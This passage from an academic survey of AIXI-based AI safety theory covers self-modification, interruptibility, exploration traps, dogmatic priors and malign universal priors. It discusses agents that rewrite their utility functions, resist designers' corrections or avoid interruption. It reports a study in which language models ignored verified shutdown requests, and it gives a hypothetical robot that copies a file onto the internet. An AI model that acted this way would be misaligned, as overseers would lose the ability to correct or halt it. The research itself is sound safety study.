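All of this depends on interpreting the missing probability as the probability of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question that interpretation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. To let AIXI pursue goals other than a sum of rewards, they had to decide how to value a history when the hypothesis stops predicting partway through. They know of no strong argument that a program's ceasing to produce output tends to coincide with a real chance of death. The program may stop even though the world continues.

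Their alternative comes from the theory of imprecise probability, which describes uncertainty with a set of probability distributions when the evidence doesn't single one out. Suppose the only possible rewards are 1 and 0.4, and a hypothesis gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned. Under the death reading, the expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.62. Under the ignorance reading, the missing 0.2 could be split between the two rewards in any proportion, so the expected reward lies between 0.7 and 0.82.

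To choose an action, the agent needs one number from that range. The Choquet integral gives the lowest. It works up through the levels of reward and multiplies each increase by the probability that the hypothesis firmly assigns to reaching that level. In the example, the agent is certain to get at least 0.4 and has a firm probability of 0.5 of getting the other 0.6, which gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. An agent that maximises this quantity prepares for the worst distribution in the set.

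With AIXI's usual rewards between 0 and 1, it makes no difference whether silence means death or ignorance of what follows. Death is worth 0, and under ignorance the agent assumes the worst continuation, which is a reward of 0 forever. The two readings differ when the lowest possible reward is not 0. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a probability of one half of ending the interaction before giving it. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if silence means death, so the agent takes action 1. If silence means ignorance, the agent assumes a reward of 1 per step after the interaction ends, because that is the lowest possible reward. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes action 2.

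The Choquet integral also removes the suicidal agent. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation after the percepts stop is a reward of −1 at every step, so an agent that expects −0.5 per step while they continue will want them to continue. By the definition of the integral, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers all values equally, including the value of the unassigned probability. The shift made death attractive only because interpreting that probability as death kept its value at 0.

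The ignorance reading also has a computational advantage. No program can calculate AIXI's values exactly, but some values are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can produce increasing estimates that converge to the true value. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value is lower semicomputable for any utility function that is continuous, non-negative and itself lower semicomputable. Under the death reading, the standard value can fail to be lower semicomputable when rewards are negative. The practical benefit is modest because known methods for approximating AIXI require only a weaker property, but lower semicomputability can help prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, converges.

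Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. One could instead rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Whether AIXI with negative rewards seeks shutdown therefore depends on a choice of interpretation that the mathematics doesn't determine.

### Changing its own policy or goals

AIXI's formula leaves out self-modification because the agent's actions affect only the environment. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) extends the model so that every action has a second part, which selects either the agent's next policy (a rule that assigns an action to every history) or its next utility function. The extended model allows any modification at any step, which overstates what a real agent could do. An agent that chooses not to modify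 itself under these conditions should therefore make the same choice when it has fewer options.

In the paper's running example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose ten games remain, a win is worth 1, and the agent would normally win six. After the rewrite, it would value every move equally and win only one game. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

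| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to choose later moves | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Either the present or the future one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will actually have | 6 | 1 |

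Everitt and colleagues prove that it is optimal for the hedonistic agent to rewrite itself by always choosing the utility function that returns 1, since no other plan can score higher. Afterwards it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its inflated utility. In reward tampering, by contrast, the agent keeps its goal and interferes with an external reward signal.

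The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. It judges the ten games by the original standard but assumes that its present policy will play them, so it leaves the lost games out of its calculation. It might rewrite itself or damage its own circuits by accident, and it would do either for an option that it calculated to be worth slightly more. AIXI is built on the assumption that its actions can never affect it, and Everitt and colleagues say that agents built this way are typically ignorant in this sense.

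Only the realistic agent declines the rewrite, for the same reason that current-RF optimization keeps an agent from counting rocks as diamonds. It never switches to a policy that does worse by its current utility function, so its successor is also optimal by that function and will reason the same way at the next step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations, and its designers don't have to list forbidden changes in the utility function. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It doesn't cover changes to the chess program itself, which the agent could still alter to report wins that never happened.

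### Why protecting a goal means resisting correction

The realistic agent evaluates a repair to its utility function the same way it evaluates a bug. Suppose the designers realise that they wanted a patient teacher who lets beginners win, and they prepare a corrected utility function that would lead the agent to win only two of the ten games. Judged by its current utility function, the correction would mean four fewer wins, so the agent would accept any loss smaller than four wins to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues accept this consequence. They add that if the designers meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned more about what they wanted, a realistic agent would modify itself so that it no longer learns.

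The previous section's remedy, planning as though the present function will always guide the agent's actions, makes the agent ignorant in the sense used here. It expects to win six games either way, so it won't give up anything to prevent the correction or, for the same reason, accidental damage to its goals. To distinguish correction from damage, an agent would have to value having the goals its designers consider right, which none of the three value functions captures.

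Current language models also sometimes continue a task after being told to stop. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded programming sessions and gave seven models a way to verify that a request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions with real developers. The open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on the second benchmark. In the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

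The models' stated reasons partly match the theory. In 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses, depending on the setting, the stated reason was that the task came first. But on the second benchmark, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious. Biyani and colleagues also caution that stated reasons don't establish what motivated a model. A habit of finishing tasks could produce the same responses without any calculation about the agent's future goals.

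### Interrupting a learner safely

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid its off switch without understanding what the switch is. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers care more about the boxes outside.

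Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. If π is the policy the agent has learned and π^INT is the one that takes over during an interruption, the agent's actual probability of taking action a after history h is

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{INT}(a\mid h) + \big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

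Here I(h) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has pressed the button, and θ_t is the probability that the agent then obeys at step t. θ_t has to stay below one early on, since constant interruptions could prevent the agent from exploring enough to learn its task, but it must approach one over time.

Let θ_t be the probability that an interruption attempted at time t takes effect, where θ_t approaches 1 over time. A learner is safely interruptible if, for every rule about when to interrupt it and what it does then, some sequence θ_t lets it learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning together.

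Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, differ on this test because of a single term. Both keep a table estimating how much future reward each action will bring in each state. After every step, they adjust an estimate using the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. To estimate what comes next, Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate in the next state, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes there. If an interruption forces a bad action, Sarsa therefore includes that action's value when it updates its estimate for the previous step, but Q-learning does not.

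Orseau and Armstrong construct an environment in which Sarsa learns to avoid being interrupted. One course of action is worth 2 without interruptions but passes through a state where people may interrupt the agent. The alternative is worth 1.8 and avoids that state. When interruptions occur at least half the time, the first course is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to take the alternative. Q-learning still learns the first course. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. These proofs assume that there are finitely many states, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

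AIXI is a poor candidate for safe interruptibility because it may stop exploring before it has found the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong instead use a universal agent that Lattimore and Hutter designed in 2011, which acts on the first hypothesis in a fixed list that still fits its history and sometimes explores at random. They prove that a slightly modified version is safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment, in the weaker sense that its average shortfall from the best policy goes to zero. In the proof, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption rises very slowly, as θ_t = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, the agent still has a 7% chance of ignoring an interruption at the millionth step, and that chance takes about 10⁴³ steps to fall to 1%. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the probability of obeying could rise faster.

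They also leave open whether every kind of learner can be made safely interruptible, and say the answer is unclear for methods that search directly for a good policy. They assume, too, that the designers have written a correct reward function. A safely interruptible agent with the wrong function returns to the wrong task after every interruption. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) therefore treats safe interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building agents that let their makers correct mistakes in them.

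Orseau and Armstrong prove that an agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive, interruptions included, is not in general safely interruptible. By definition, a safely interruptible agent must act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so, much like the agent that disregards its own modifications. It therefore has no reason to avoid interruption, but also no reason to prepare for it. For example, it will start carrying a heavy box at one minute to two even if its operators stop it at two o'clock every night.

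## Exploration, traps and badly chosen priors

The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Most reinforcement learning theory makes the same assumption, called ergodicity. It rules out traps, which are situations from which the agent can never recover. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that the assumption is attractive because, if every error is reversible, an algorithm can try every possible behaviour and still have time to make up for a bad start.

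An agent's regret is the reward it loses by not following the best policy from the start. Theorists usually call a problem learnable if regret grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A single trap can prevent this. In Hutter's example with two environments, where the first action decides all future reward, an agent that chooses by coin toss loses an average of 0.5 per step forever in either environment. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) therefore proves its bound on regret only under a recoverability assumption. This assumption requires that, whatever the agent has done so far, the best it can still achieve approaches what it could have achieved without mistakes.

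Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that ergodicity, the assumption that an agent can recover from any mistake, is not a harmless simplification, because an algorithm that assumes it ignores exactly the failures that are permanent. Many other simplifying assumptions are harmless. For example, an algorithm designed for bell-shaped noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape.

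AIXI doesn't assume ergodicity, but it explores only when it expects the information to be worth the reward it risks, so its caution depends on its prior.

### An agent that stops exploring

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward and 1/4 to its giving one from the start, and divides the remaining 1/4 among later starting steps. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5.

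Trying action 1 once at the first step is worth 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, so the agent should explore. But if it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action will ever give a reward is then 1/103. Another try is worth at most 1/103 × 1 + 102/103 × 0.45, or about 0.46, so the agent takes the reward of 0.5 forever, even if action 1 starts giving rewards at step 101.

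Hutter conjectured that AIXI would, on average, end up acting optimally in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010). The key to his proof was that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that with an unlucky prior AIXI may never explore at all. Take any computable policy π, however silly, and any universal prior ξ. Now define an environment ν that produces percepts just as ξ does for as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The dogmatic prior mixes the two:

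$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here ε is a small positive number. The result is still a universal prior, because every program keeps some weight. After rescaling, the threat ν has weight 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior has weight ε/(1 + ε).

With ε = 1/4, the threat has weight 0.8. Suppose that obeying π yields a reward of 0.3 per step, and that deviating would yield 1 per step if the threat is empty. The expected reward for deviating is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 per step, so AIXI obeys. A single reward above zero after a deviation would disprove the threat, but AIXI never deviates. While it obeys, the threat and the ordinary prior predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule leaves the threat's weight at 0.8 even after a million steps. AIXI correctly predicts its reward of 0.3 per step, but if the threat is empty, it gives up another 0.7 per step forever.

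Under a dogmatic prior, deviating from the policy π is never worth more than ε/(1 + ε), so AIXI follows π as long as it expects more than ε reward from it. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

Solomonoff induction avoids this problem because a predictor receives the next bit whatever it predicted. Changing the universal machine adds at most a fixed number of errors when the sequence is deterministic. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no comparable protection. The machine behind a dogmatic prior need not be very unusual, since with ε = 1/4 it can run any program written for the ordinary machine once a few bits are added.

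They also construct an indifference prior for an AIXI with a lifetime of m steps. The prior's universal Turing machine uses the first m bits of every program as a key that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Since all keys are equally likely, AIXI expects the same mixture of percepts whatever it does. It therefore rates all policies as equally good, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

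One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* proposes a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to try various actions. This would show the agent that the threat in the example above is false. But another dogmatic prior could contain a threat that begins only after the learning phase. The operator would also have to know which actions are safe to force. A more obvious reply is that nobody would choose a machine that gives the agent such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. The same difficulty arises in the philosophical dispute over simplicity.

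A dogmatic prior could also keep AIXI following a safe policy, at least while that policy yields enough reward. But anyone who could write down a safe and useful policy could run it directly, without AIXI.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

These priors undermine two of the main results in AIXI's favour. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that when the environments include all computable ones, every policy has this property, even one that always takes the same action. If a rival policy is supposed to beat a given policy, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The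 rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot do at least as well in all of them.

The other result is that AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but only if the agent and the measure use the same universal machine. If AIXI has a suitable dogmatic prior, its score on a measure based on an ordinary machine can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. AIXI can also score badly without any change to its prior, if the measure gives nearly all its weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever. If the measure uses a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

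This weakens the argument for studying AIXI as the agent that would win a conflict, because which agent scores highest depends on the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. But their proofs show only that bad priors exist, not how AIXI would behave with a sensibly chosen prior.

### What it means to become optimal in the end

An obvious remedy is to demand that the agent explore enough to overcome any prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this demand. Let V with superscript π and subscript μ be the expected reward of policy π in environment μ, averaged over the future with weights that make distant rewards count less. Let V* be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

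$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

as t grows, and weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average shortfall vanishes:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<k}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<k})\big] \to 0$$

In environments that involve chance, each limit must hold with probability 1. An agent that makes a serious mistake at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can meet the weak demand, because it makes only 20 such mistakes in the first million steps, but it fails the strong one because the mistakes never stop.

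Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent that has entered a trap with no reward therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable in environments with traps.

Even these weaker demands are hard to meet. Suppose an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent explores at step t with probability 1/t. On average, it will try the opportunity only once, even if it runs forever. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, given a computable discount function. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called Inq that explores at random and is strongly asymptotically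 optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, provided its horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

### Why exploring enough is fatal

The 2020 paper by the same three researchers shows a drawback of such a guarantee. It assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, any event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it, with probability 1.

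The proof first shows that the agent must try every short plan infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent keeps finding itself on a roof, but jumps off nine times and never again. A second environment is identical to the true one until the tenth jump, after which it gives a reward of 1 forever. A program can compute this environment, so the guarantee covers it. The agent never makes the tenth jump, so it behaves identically in both environments. But in the second, jumping would be worth 1 each time the agent stands on a roof, and the value it gets by not jumping stays below 1 by a margin that never vanishes. This contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any finite number of jumps, so the agent must jump infinitely often. For plans of several steps, Cohen and colleagues extend the argument one step at a time.

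If each attempt destroys the agent with a probability of at least p, its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − p)^N. With p = 1%, that is about 0.7% after 500 attempts, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if no recurring situation gives it a real chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction would also have lost most of their other abilities. A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents when the danger is available in a lasting share of all steps.

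The dogmatic prior and this proof both rely on an outcome the agent hasn't tested. Under the dogmatic prior, the threat of hell keeps the agent obedient, so it never finds out whether the hell is real. In the proof, the agent has to jump in case that leads to heaven, however little weight its prior gives the possibility, because the guarantee has to hold in every environment. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

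An agent that weighs what it could lose by exploring, as AIXI does, may stop exploring too early, while one that explores enough to be sure of becoming optimal will be destroyed or incapacitated. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them depends on its prior. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop exploring, given the alternative, and propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor.

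They also tested three exploring agents, including Inq, on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gives a reward of −30 forever. The agents explored until they fell into traps. This illustrates the theorem, but it doesn't show how soon a real explorer would fall into a trap, because the agents were simplified versions that planned six steps ahead and the traps were common. The theorem doesn't give a time limit either. Inq explores less and less often, so its fatal attempt could come too late to matter in practice.

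### Narrower classes of environments

The theorem applies to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, but nobody needs an agent that succeeds in all of them. The proof uses an environment that works like ours until somebody has jumped off a roof ten times, and then rewards the jumper forever. If the designers can exclude such environments, the agent may stop jumping and still meet its guarantee. The theorem is therefore a poor prediction of what any particular real system will do.

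Cohen and colleagues chose the broad class because an advanced agent in the real world can't observe the full state of its surroundings or list all the states they might be in. They argue that if the difficulty arose only in small models, one could expect it to disappear as AI improves, just as one could expect self-driving cars to stop crashing.

Their reply doesn't show that the class has to include every computable world, but narrowing it helps only if that removes the traps or lets the agent know where they are. Hutter's example has just two environments, and no agent does well in both. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a setting in which each round carries some chance of catastrophe and the agent can ask a mentor what to do. A risk of 0.1% per round leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. They prove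 that in general an algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary learner could learn in a setting without catastrophes, their agent's rate of asking falls to zero, and so does its regret. The narrow class helps here, though the agent still learns about the dangers from the mentor.

As Cohen and colleagues point out, parents spend years keeping a child's surroundings close to ergodic, so that a mistake may break the child's arm but won't be fatal. A simulator that restarts after every failure does the same for a machine. The agent must then work out what would be fatal elsewhere from experience in which nothing was.

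## Hypotheses that could manipulate the predictor

A dogmatic prior comes from an unlucky choice of universal machine. In his 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that ordinary universal machines may have a related problem. Some short programs simulate whole universes with intelligent inhabitants, who might work out that somebody is using the universal prior to make decisions and try to influence those decisions. Researchers call the prior "malign" if such programs have enough weight in it to succeed.

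The argument depends on the universal prior penalising long programs but not slow ones. A program that simulates a universe for billions of years has the same weight as one of equal length that finishes in a second.

### How the inhabitants would gain influence

Suppose people feed the bits from a camera into a Solomonoff predictor and rely on its forecasts for an important decision. The hypothesis they want it to use is a program that simulates our universe and outputs the camera's bits. The laws of physics may take few bits to write down, but the program also has to locate this camera in the universe and convert its physical state into bits.

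An indirect program might be shorter than a direct one. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) illustrates this with an invented programming language that ignores most characters unless they are repeated ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to type the command that runs ordinary Python code, repeating each letter ten times, and then give it the Python code as quoted text. Similarly, the shortest program that outputs the camera's bits might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants produce those bits.

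A universe with inhabitants may take few bits to specify. Xu uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. He estimates 4 bytes for the rule in the most favourable programming language, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for reading out one cell at regular intervals. He rounds the total to 16 bytes and gives a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8-byte figure is a guess, since nobody has found such a pattern.

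If the inhabitants discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that programs simulating their universe have considerable weight in the universal prior. They would then find and take control of the places a short program is most likely to read from, such as the cells that were alive at the start. They would also simulate other civilisations to find out who uses the prior for important decisions, and send out the data those predictors are about to see.

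As long as the inhabitants send correct data, Bayes' rule doesn't reduce the program's weight relative to the honest hypothesis. They can wait for a decision they care about and then send something else. For example, if somebody asks the predictor which computer program to write and run next, the inhabitants could answer with one that serves their own goals. Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns malign need not be longer than one that simply predicts well, because the inhabitants think of the change in behaviour themselves and it isn't written into the program.

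### Counting the bits

Whether this would work depends on which program is shorter. The numbers in this example are invented, except for two explained below.

| What the program has to specify | Honest hypothesis | Simulated inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Where to read the output | 200 bits | 13 bits |
| That the inhabitants make the attempt | none | 7 bits |
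| Which data they imitate | none | 160 bits |
| Total | 600 bits | 580 bits |

The malign program is 20 bits shorter, so it starts with 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight of the honest one.

Christiano gave the 7-bit figure when he retold his argument in the comments on Michael Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). If the inhabitants have only a 1% chance of making the attempt, the penalty is about 7 bits, because 1/100 is roughly 2⁻⁷.

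The inhabitants need only 160 bits to pick out the camera's data because they can ignore most of the places a program could read from, such as the inside of a star. Xu guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest them, which saves 10 bits. He also guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a universal machine that gives the inhabitants' universe a large weight, which saves another 20 to 30 bits (the example uses 30). Researchers call the saving from the choice of machine the "anthropic update".

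With the lower figure, the malign program's advantage shrinks to 10 bits, or a factor of about a thousand. If reading the output took 53 bits instead of 13, the honest program would be 20 bits shorter and have a million times the weight. Nobody knows the real numbers well enough to say which program has more weight. The answer depends only on the difference in length between the two programs, which Xu's estimate doesn't determine. He estimates that the data leading up to an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information, so a few hundred bytes to specify an inhabited universe would be a small part of any program that fits them. One reviewer of Xu's post complains that nobody has tried to count the inhabited universes and the users of the prior among programs of a given length.

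Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, considers a version in which the inhabitants of a universe called Adversaria simulate our world, Predictoria, and interfere with the simulation around important decisions. He quotes a calculation by a commenter, Wei Dai, who assumes that both universes have the same laws P. The two program lengths are then

$$K(P)+K(\text{start of Predictoria}\mid P)+K(\text{our location})$$

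$$K(P)+K(\text{start of Adversaria}\mid P)+K(\text{location of the simulation})$$

The laws cancel out, so the comparison depends on the starting conditions and the locations. Wei Dai argued that a trillion simulations would together far outweigh the one real Predictoria. Wyeth answers that running a trillion simulations doesn't multiply their total weight by a trillion. If it takes about 40 bits to specify one of the trillion simulations, each has about a trillionth of the weight that a single simulation would have had.

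Wyeth initially rejected Christiano's argument because the Adversaria hypothesis would also have to specify our planet. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data come from a device that somebody built. The honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify this, while the Adversaria hypothesis already implies most of it because Adversaria's inhabitants care only about decision-makers. He compares the predictor to someone who thinks he was unlikely to be a thinking being and concludes that a thinking creator must have made him. Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice, since Adversaria would have to be a simple universe where intelligent life evolves fairly early, has enormous computing power and cares a great deal about other universes.

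### Can the inhabitants find the output?

Cohen's main objection is that the inhabitants can't learn where their universe's output comes from. A Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, can simulate a universe on its work tapes and write its predictions on a separate output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants would see the same world whatever the machine wrote. In Cohen's example, the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which can write 0, write 1 or write nothing. That leaves 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the inhabitants can't reduce with any amount of intelligence or effort.

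Christiano agrees that the inhabitants would never find out whether their efforts had worked. But he thinks they could send the same message in many ways at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or by running experiments at energies that never occur naturally. They can succeed without guessing all 80 instructions, as long as they control more of the plausible outputs than the honest hypothesis gets from one camera, which nobody designed to be easy for a Turing machine to read. He admits that the camera has the advantages of existing earlier in history and in a world with less going on, but he considers them tiny.

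Cohen's point about uncertainty is correct, but it doesn't refute this reply, which compares two small shares of all possible output rules. Neither side calculates those shares. Cohen also doubts that the inhabitants would deviate even if they could. If they believe their world keeps running only because its output is useful, a false prediction could end it, and most would presumably vote against making one.

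Whether the inhabitants would find manipulation worth the resources is also in dispute. The prior doesn't penalise computation, but they would have to use their own resources to simulate other civilisations, and they might prefer to keep those resources for themselves. Xu answers that one large commitment of resources could give them influence over many universes. He concedes that they would need more if they had to reproduce another world's history precisely. This suggests using precise historical data to choose the predictor's universal machine, so that outsiders can't easily work out which machine to target.

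Inhabitants of different universes would also want different things, so their influence might cancel out. Xu replies that a single simple universe could dominate, because weight falls exponentially with program length. If none did, a hundred equally influential civilisations could each act with a probability of 1%.

### Why a finite number of errors may not be enough

Solomonoff's theorem limits the predictor's total error over an endless sequence. One reviewer of Xu's post argues that this rules out lasting manipulation. With enough data, no computable method predicts better than Solomonoff induction, so inhabitants who keep distorting the predictions will lose their influence. In the example above, suppose the correct bit is certain and the malign program gives it a probability of only one half. Each distortion reduces the program's advantage by one bit, so after 20 distortions the two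 programs have equal weight.

But a single distortion might be enough. One completely wrong prediction adds at most 1 to the total, so the bound of about 347 for a 1,000-bit environment easily allows it. The theorem counts an error about tomorrow's weather the same as an error about whether a new machine is safe to switch on. According to a reply to the reviewer, it is enough for trouble that people get no feedback on some important decisions and that the inhabitants can recognise which ones, but the problem is unimportant if people do get feedback and have time to recover from a mistake.

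Wyeth argues that fear of Adversaria should eventually fade. A hypothesis that predicts interference at a particular moment has to specify that moment. Few moments can have short descriptions, since there are only 1,023 strings of fewer than 10 bits. The predictor therefore assigns less probability to such hypotheses as those moments pass without interference. Wyeth concedes that the fear could take many years to fade.

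The theorem protects AIXI even less, because a malign hypothesis, like a dogmatic prior, can keep the agent obedient with a threat that the agent never tests. In the comments on his post, Wyeth says that threats may therefore stay credible longer than promises. A promised reward that doesn't arrive is evidence against the hypothesis that predicted it.

### Penalising long computations

An obvious defence is to make slow programs less probable. The speed prior does this with a penalty that grows with the logarithm of running time. If the penalty is one bit for each doubling, the malign program in the table loses its 20-bit advantage once it takes about a million times as long as the honest one. Simulating the evolution of a civilisation that then simulates other civilisations would take an enormous amount of time. The honest program is also slow if it simulates our universe from the beginning,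 so a faster approximation might be more probable than either.

That approximation could still be malign. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that a hypothesis doesn't have to simulate the aliens in detail. A short, fast program could reason in general terms about how likely Earth is to be a copy that aliens built, and what they would want to do with it. One commenter doubts this, because the program would still have to work out what the aliens would send, which seems to require simulating them. Xu also reports an argument by AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program may search for other programs to do its work. Making sure that those programs are fast too could take more time than it saves, so a slow and possibly malign one could be part of the fastest solution.

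A speed penalty therefore weakens the original argument, but nobody has shown that it makes a prior safe. The problem may not be specific to Solomonoff induction. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) holds that a more general argument leads to the same conclusion without Solomonoff induction. One of Xu's reviewers thinks that any powerful agent is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations of its own inputs and can reason well about who might be simulating it.

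### Malign hypotheses and inner misalignment

Inner alignment is the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. In the 2026 discussion of Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, one commenter objected that AIXI is no help with this question, because its objective is part of its definition. Another replied that researchers first thought of inner misalignment while studying AIXI.

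Wyeth explains that AIXI has to learn from experience where its reward comes from, so a malign hypothesis with too much weight can give it a wrong picture of how its reward is produced. As a result, AIXI may not explore enough to correct the mistake.

Suppose a robot controlled by AIXI has earned reward for tidying a warehouse for a year. The honest hypothesis predicts that tidying will keep earning reward. A malign hypothesis with a million times the weight predicted every past reward equally well, but predicts that from tomorrow, only copying a certain file onto the internet will earn reward. The malign hypothesis has far more weight, so the robot copies the file. To its operators, the robot would seem to have secretly cared about the file all along. Wyeth says this resembles goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system behaves well in training but pursues a different goal in new circumstances.

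The resemblance is only partial, because the robot is still trying to get reward and is wrong about how to get it. Evidence that copying the file earns no reward would therefore change its behaviour. A trained network may not be trying to get reward at all, so the same evidence might not change what it does. Wyeth admits that goals and beliefs are hard to separate, and that he is unsure how much of inner misalignment the AIXI version captures.

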